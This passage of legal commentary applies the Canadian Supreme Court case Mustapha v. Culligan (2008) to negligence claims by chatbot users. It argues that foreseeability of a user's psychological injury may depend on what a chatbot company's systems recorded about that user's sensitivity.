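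*Mustapha v. Culligan* (2008) is the harder Canadian case for chatbot users. A man developed a major depressive disorder after seeing dead flies in a bottle of drinking water. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected his claim because he had not shown that a person of ordinary fortitude would foreseeably suffer serious injury from the sight. A chatbot company could argue that most people can talk to its product for months without becoming ill. But the court indicated that the ordinary-fortitude standard need not apply strictly when the defendant knew of the claimant's sensitivity. Whether a user's injury was foreseeable could therefore depend on what the company's systems had recorded about that user.
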